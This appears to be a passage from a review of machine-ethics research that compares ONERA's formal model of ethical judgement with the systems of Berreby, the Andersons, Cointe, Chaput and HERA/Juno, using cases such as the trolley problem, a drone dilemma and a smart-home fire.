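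Berreby's rules would also treat ONERA's drone dilemma differently. In Berreby's program, an event is undesirable only if it removes a right, and a drone has no rights unless a designer lists some. Sacrificing the drone would therefore pass the means test, which it fails in the ONERA model.

### Counting lives and entering answers

Bonnemains and colleagues are right that the 2015 program reduces proportionality to a count of lives, since it weights each event by the number of people involved. Berreby and colleagues presented this count as one of many possible measures.

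More seriously, the program uses the count only to compare harms and benefits in pairs and never adds them up. An action that killed two people in each of three crashes and saved five would pass, because two is less than five, even though six people would die. An action that killed two people but saved five in one place and one in another would fail, because two is more than one. ONERA's EachForOne criterion also fails to add up harms, so Bonnemains and colleagues were not well placed to point this out.

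Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, had dealt with both problems eight months before ONERA's article appeared. For each good or bad aspect of an event, their newer program multiplies three numbers: how many people it affects, how much weight their group has, and how important the right or value at stake is. It then adds up the results for the good aspects and subtracts those for the bad. Bonnemains and colleagues cite only the 2015 paper. Part of their worry remains, because they doubt that human lives and strategic goods can be compared on a numerical scale at all, and the newer program needs one.

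The 2017 framework also separates a theory of the Good, which states what is valuable, from a theory of the Right, which states what is permitted. Researchers can replace one and keep the rest. In the example, a doctor has three treatments to choose from, each tried on 100 patients:

- Alpha cures 15 and kills 20.
- Beta cures 30 and kills 25.
- Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of the cured survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who died.

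If the good is defined as curing people, act utilitarianism permits only Gamma, which has the best balance of cures over deaths. Double effect permits only Beta, since Alpha kills more people than it cures and Gamma uses deaths as a means. If a right to life replaces this value, every patient who survives counts in a treatment's favour, including those it leaves unchanged. The balances become 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, so act utilitarianism permits only Alpha. The same theory of the Right now permits the least deadly treatment, Alpha, instead of the deadliest, Gamma.

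The complaint about programs that are given the answer also applies to much of the ONERA model, because its verdicts follow almost directly from what the designers enter. To judge a variant of the story, the designers must reconsider those entries, whereas Berreby's team could move a person to another section of track and run the program again.

Berreby's programs need moral inputs too, since no solver can work out from the position of a train that people have a right to live. Their advantage is that an input such as "life is a right" applies to every scene, unlike "pushing this man is bad", which applies to only one. This advantage shrinks in the medical example, where Berreby and her co-authors simply enter that deaths in the Gamma group produce cures and declare that each treatment aims to cure.

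*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) adds omissions to the model. An omission occurs whenever an agent could have performed an action but did not, and it has its own consequences. The paper also distinguishes causing an event from enabling another person's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, Pat causes the harm and John enables Pat's action.

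The program can then rerun the story with different choices to examine an agent's responsibility, testing whether the outcome would have occurred anyway, whether anything else could have produced it, and whether the agent made it unavoidable. A cook who lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can come in, has made a fire unavoidable, unlike one who expects the next baker to turn the oven off. The ONERA model has no such tests because it is built on the assumption that the agent is responsible for its own decisions.

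### The Andersons' judged cases

In 2005, the Andersons and their colleague Armen presented MedEthEx, a medical adviser program. As Bonnemains and colleagues describe it, the program uses three duties adapted from a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: to protect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm to the patient, and promote the patient's welfare. Each is a prima facie duty, binding unless a weightier one overrides it. The program is designed to respect all three where possible, and it learns which matters more in a conflict from earlier cases for which people have supplied the right decision.

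Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that would help. Respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, while concern for welfare favours trying again to persuade the patient. Ethicists might judge that the doctor should accept a well-informed refusal of a minor treatment, but should try again with a patient who has misunderstood and may die. A learning program could look for a rule that fits both verdicts, for instance that autonomy prevails unless the choice is badly informed and the danger is grave. It could then apply the rule to a patient the ethicists had not considered.

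MedEthEx had a fixed list of duties, but for GenEth, a later system, the Andersons wanted the machine to generate both the duties and the morally relevant features. GenEth uses inductive logic programming, which derives general logical rules from examples. The program could discard duties that had become obsolete, and perhaps form ethical concepts that had not occurred to ethicists.

Bonnemains and colleagues doubt that induction can work for ethical dilemmas. They argue that it generalises from what people did in some cases, but ethics depends heavily on context. A program might arrive at "thou shalt not harm", but they think finding the right law for a case such as the footbridge is complicated, if not impossible.

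The footbridge is a poor example for their argument. Most people reject the push, as Berreby and colleagues point out, so a program would have a majority verdict to learn from. The Doctrine of Double Effect is also a general rule that separates the push from the switch, and ONERA programmed it. The difficulty lies in how people describe the examples. If each description records only how many people die and survive, the two stories are identical and no rule can separate them. A program that can add features, as the Andersons intended for GenEth, might find the missing feature. The objection is stronger for the drone dilemma, where there may be no agreed verdict.

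*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) argues, on the contrary, that deductive logic alone is not enough because experts cannot write rules for every situation. Its proposed chatbot therefore combines answer set programming with inductive learning. Bonnemains and colleagues had raised much the same objection to Ganascia's exceptions. If people cannot write all the exceptions and programs cannot learn them, somebody has to assess each new situation by hand, as ONERA's designers do.

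Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), also in ETHICAA, made different criticisms in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*. They observed that the Andersons' approach still needs human experts to describe many situations, and that learning too little or too much from the examples can lead to unethical behaviour. Both points are fair, but their claim that such a program reasons by proximity to past cases and has no explicit ethical knowledge fits GenEth badly, because inductive logic programming produces explicit rules.

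### Cointe's ranked principles

Cointe and colleagues gave their agent beliefs, desires, moral rules and a ranked list of ethical principles. In their version of the lying case, the agent can tell a killer where a fugitive is, lie, or refuse to answer. Refusing satisfies all three of its principles, so the agent chooses it. The agent can also judge others, from its own standpoint or theirs. In another example, Robin Hood condemns Little John for giving money to Peter, but approves once he adopts Little John's belief that Peter is poor.

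Bonnemains and colleagues object that this work neither explains how an agent determines that an action is right nor examines what the action causes. The lying example supports the second objection, because telling the killer the truth satisfies double effect there and lying does not, with no causal analysis to support either verdict. But the ranking gives the agent a way to choose when its principles conflict, which the ONERA model lacks.

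| Approach | People supply | The program derives | Way of settling a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganascia | Principles, consequences and, except for Kant, values | Acts that fit the chosen philosophy | A ranking of consequences, a test of universal adoption, or a principle with exceptions |
| Berreby and colleagues | Conditions and effects of events, rights, numbers of people | What each action causes and prevents, and whether it is permitted | Rules of double effect, with a choice of other principles from 2017 |
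| The Andersons | Judged cases and, for MedEthEx, a list of duties | Which duty prevails in which circumstances | Priorities learned from the cases |
| Cointe and colleagues | Beliefs, desires, moral rules, ranked principles | The rightful action, and judgements of other agents | The ranking of principles |
| ONERA model | Facts, effects, causal links, the nature of each decision, preferences, proportionality | One judgement per framework for each decision | None between frameworks |

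## How later researchers used and criticised the model

Few researchers have criticised the ONERA model directly. Most papers that cite it cover it in a sentence or a table row, and the closest work to an extension adapts one definition from Bonnemains's thesis. Other researchers have tested similar ideas in their own systems, and some of their results are relevant to the model even when the researchers don't mention it.

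### ONERA's plan for justifications

In the abstract of their 2018 article, Bonnemains and colleagues present a tool that computes a judgement and explains why a decision is ethically acceptable or not. By 2019, ONERA was advertising a doctorate, supervised by Tessier and Saurel, because the judgements still needed to be justified to people. Both statements can be true if "explains" only means showing the derivation. In the drone dilemma, the model can show that interposing the drone fails double effect because the drone's destruction leads to the civilians' safety, but an operator who reads this still doesn't know why that should count against saving them.

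The proposed justifications were meant for whoever is responsible for the robot's choice. If the robot is fully autonomous, that person is the designer of its algorithm, who would use them when deciding what the robot should compute. If the robot shares authority with an operator, the operator is responsible and would use them to settle a disagreement with the robot during the mission.

A proposed thesis was to add further ethical frameworks, study how programs generate arguments, and work out how to present the justifications. Experiments would follow in which participants acted as robot operators. These would be valuable because the 2018 article relies on worked examples, and most operators in the earlier crash experiment had not noticed the robot's suggestion. It is unclear whether anyone wrote the thesis. Tessier continued to work on the subject, and her biography on the CCNE site lists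 modelling ethical reasoning as a focus of her research.

### Mentions and a classification

Some citations show very little about how researchers used or judged the model. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) mentions the 2018 article in one sentence of its literature review, describing it as a proposal of formal notations for ethical norms. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) lists the article in its bibliography, which does not imply endorsement.

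In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) classified the ONERA model alongside dozens of other systems. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) counts 49 papers in their survey and calls it the only systematic review in machine ethics. Many newcomers to the field probably first meet the model through this survey.

Later researchers class the ONERA model as top-down and as "configurable ethics", a label for systems that can run several ethical theories and let the builder choose among them. Ganascia's 2007 programs and Cointe's agents have the same label. The label only partly fits the ONERA model. A builder could add or drop an ethical framework, but the model applies all its frameworks to every decision and reports each judgement, so nobody has to choose one in advance.

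Two other entries are doubtful. Tolmeijer and colleagues list the model as a way of representing ethical knowledge rather than as a system that provides judgements, although their example of such a system's output, "acceptable/non-acceptable", is almost exactly what the model returns. They also record no evaluation, although their scheme has a category for informal evaluation through example scenarios, and the trolley, footbridge and drone cases seem to belong in it.

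The rest of the survey's entry is harder to dispute. It lists a formal specification for the article but no implementation details, code, user interface or explanation of the output. The lack of explanation matches ONERA's own reason for advertising the doctorate. Similar gaps were common in the survey, where over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, and only about 35 per cent of the systems explained their output.

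Tolmeijer and colleagues did adopt one idea from the 2018 article in their survey's classification scheme. Bonnemains and colleagues had suggested adding a fourth approach, "personal values/ethics system", to top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, because two agents may rely on different ethical systems or settle conflicts between them differently. They recognised that it cuts across the other three. Tolmeijer and colleagues therefore made it a separate yes-or-no question, whether a paper allows for machines with different ethics, and answered yes for 51 per cent of the papers.

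In their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues also ask what should happen when a system combines theories without ranking them and their results conflict. They do not apply this question to the ONERA model, which they place in another class, but it is the model's main unsolved problem.

### A learning agent that asks its user

Rémy Chaput made more use of ONERA's work. His doctoral thesis, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (2022), is about agents that learn by trial and reward to respect several moral values. His test case is a simulated electricity grid in which the agents decide how much energy to consume. He was close to the ETHICAA circle, as Boissier co-supervised the thesis and Bonnet reviewed it.

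In the chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, Chaput starts from the definition of a dilemma in Bonnemains's 2019 thesis. That definition requires every available decision to be unsatisfactory, by nature or because of its consequences, which makes it close to the ETHICAA test.

Chaput needed a definition because an agent that merges its scores cannot detect a dilemma. Suppose one action scores 0.5 on each of two moral values, and another scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Their averages are equal, so an agent that uses only averages has no basis for choosing between them, although the first action is a compromise and the second abandons one value entirely. Chaput keeps a separate score for each value, much as the ONERA model keeps a separate judgement for each framework.

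Bonnemains's model is symbolic, with labels such as "bad" for the nature of a decision, whereas Chaput's agents use only numbers. Chaput therefore redefined an action as unsatisfactory if another action scores higher on at least one value. Under this definition, every situation in his first experiments counted as a dilemma. Even an action that scored 0.9 on all four values was unsatisfactory if another scored 0.900001 on the first and zero on the others.

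Chaput's first version introduced a fault by rewording Bonnemains's idea of an unsatisfactory decision. For Bonnemains, a decision is unsatisfactory because something is wrong with it, but in Chaput's first version a decision was unsatisfactory if another action did slightly better in any respect.

Chaput solved the problem with thresholds that the user sets. For each value, the agent divides the score an action has earned by the score a perfect action would have earned after the same amount of training. The threshold is the fraction the user considers good enough, say 80 per cent for one value and 75 per cent for another. An action is acceptable if it reaches every threshold. The agent sets aside any action if another does at least as well on every value and clearly better on at least one. If none of the remaining actions is acceptable, the situation is a dilemma, and the agent asks the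 user what to do.

As in Bonnemains's definition, each action again has to meet a standard on its own, but the user sets that standard instead of the designer. A user who sets low thresholds leaves most choices to the agent, while higher thresholds lead it to ask many more questions.

The number of questions was a serious problem. Chaput wanted the agent to reuse an answer in similar dilemmas, but when he had the program group them automatically, a run of 10,000 steps produced 1,826 groups. He then let users set the boundaries of each group, so they could answer a dilemma at two in the morning differently from one at seven. He also removed nearly identical actions, which cut the list of options from as many as 20 to around four to six. An operator handling a failing drone would have less patience than a householder, so ONERA's planned authority-sharing manager would need to limit its questions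 at least as strictly.

### French-language work without the ONERA model

At Bonnet's own laboratory, Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues instead used Markov decision processes in *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques* (2023). In these processes, each action leads from one state to the next with a certain probability. Their agents can therefore handle uncertain outcomes and long sequences of choices, neither of which the ONERA model covers. The paper cites Berreby's 2017 framework and Cointe's agents but nothing from ONERA.

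For every move, they specify which moral values it promotes or betrays. The program keeps separate counts of the good caused, the harm caused, the good prevented and the harm prevented. It first finds the courses of action that do the least harm, then selects from those the ones that do the most good.

This ordering produces a choice when ONERA's utilitarian function returns "undetermined" because one option does more good and the other does less harm. The program would choose the less harmful option no matter how much good it gave up. Many utilitarians would reject this moral position.

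Stojanovski and colleagues also include virtue ethics, which ONERA left out. They represent it as a set of exemplary moves. For a self-driving car, these moves are to drive at normal speed where there are few pedestrians and slowly where there are many.

They then calculated how much value the car lost by respecting each moral constraint. On the first of three trips, a ban on high speed reduced the value by about 26 per cent. A ban on driving at normal or high speed among many pedestrians caused no loss by itself, but the two bans together reduced the value by about 36 per cent. Someone who studied each constraint separately would have missed this. The ONERA model evaluates one decision under one framework at a time, so it cannot reveal such interactions.

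Thomas Elskens, a master's student at Namur, also preferred Cointe's agents when he discussed ethical judgement. In *Formalisations informatiques du comportement éthique* (2021), he objects that their reasoning only runs in one direction, from rules and principles to a verdict, and that the prototypes simply receive their beliefs at the start. He thinks values should also affect which facts an agent treats as significant, and doubts that a purely symbolic program can do this.

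He directs the objection at Cointe, but it applies at least as well to the ONERA model. The model's designers list the facts before they apply any ethical framework, and no framework can make the program search for a fact they left out.

### HERA and the house that would not evacuate

HERA, a software library that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel presented in 2017, closely resembles the ONERA model. Like that model, it applies several moral principles, including double effect, to a formal description of a situation. HERA's description lists the possible actions, the background conditions and the consequences, with a numerical utility for each. It also contains "mechanisms", rules that specify when each consequence occurs.

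In HERA, one thing causes another if both occur and the second would not occur if the program switched off the first and changed nothing else. Users enter the causal mechanisms, and HERA works out from them which things are means to others. ONERA's designers enter that information by hand.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, set out the library's conditions for double effect. An action is permissible only if:

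1. its own utility is not negative;
2. none of its intended consequences has negative utility;
3. at least one intended consequence has positive utility;
4. nothing negative causes anything positive;
5. the utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

The fourth condition corresponds to ONERA's means test. The second and third represent intention, which the ONERA model leaves out. The fifth adds harms together, unlike ONERA's aggregation criteria.

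Dennis and Fisher used these conditions in Juno, their re-implementation of HERA, for a program that controls a house. In their example, there is a fire and it is dark. The program can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People can leave only if they can see. Their safety has a utility of 10, and keeping the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity.

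The sensible course is to do both, for a total of 9. But if the lights were off, people could not see, so they would not leave and would not be safe. The lights being on is therefore a cause of their safety. Because it also has negative utility, the fourth condition forbids the house from saving its occupants this way, since it would be using something slightly bad as a means.

In the published example, the designers listed the lights being on as an intended consequence of switching them on, so that action also breaks the second condition. The other three options fail the fifth condition because none has a positive total. Double effect therefore permits none of the four options, as in ONERA's footbridge dilemma, though hardly anyone would call this situation a dilemma.

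As in the drone case, the program treats a minor material loss as an evil and forbids the rescue because that loss helps to save people. Dennis and Fisher are inclined to encode the electricity use as a separate effect of the lights being on, so that it no longer helps to cause the escape. An engineer could re-encode the drone's sacrifice in a similar way.

An engineer using HERA's automatic test for causes would still have to make that decision, because the moral result depends on how the mechanism is written, even though it looks like a plain statement of physics. The test forbids the sacrifice if the mechanism is "the civilians are safe if the drone is destroyed", but the fourth condition no longer rules it out if the mechanism is "the civilians are safe if the drone is in the missile's path".

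Dennis and Fisher used the smart home example to argue against the view that a system is correct once the people concerned have approved the values in it. They were not criticising the ONERA model, which they do not cite. They had built the example themselves without noticing the consequence, and the team behind Juno could not at first agree on how to resolve it. This weakens ONERA's hope that a formal model will let people locate the subjective choices. People can trace a bad verdict to its source once they have seen it, but they may not foresee it from reading the inputs.

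Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking such programs in two ways. The first is to verify that the program follows the chosen theory. The second is to take a scenario with an agreed answer and test whether the program gives that answer under every variation, for instance whether the program for the house always chooses evacuation in a fire, by day or night. In earlier work on an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing, they used software to check every combination of four possible landing plans, and confirmed that the aircraft would choose a public road only when no empty field was available.

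Engineers could check the ONERA model in the same way. They might require that no framework reject a decision that saves lives and sacrifices only a machine. The model's encoding of the drone dilemma would fail this test, and the designers would have to change the encoding or defend the rejection.
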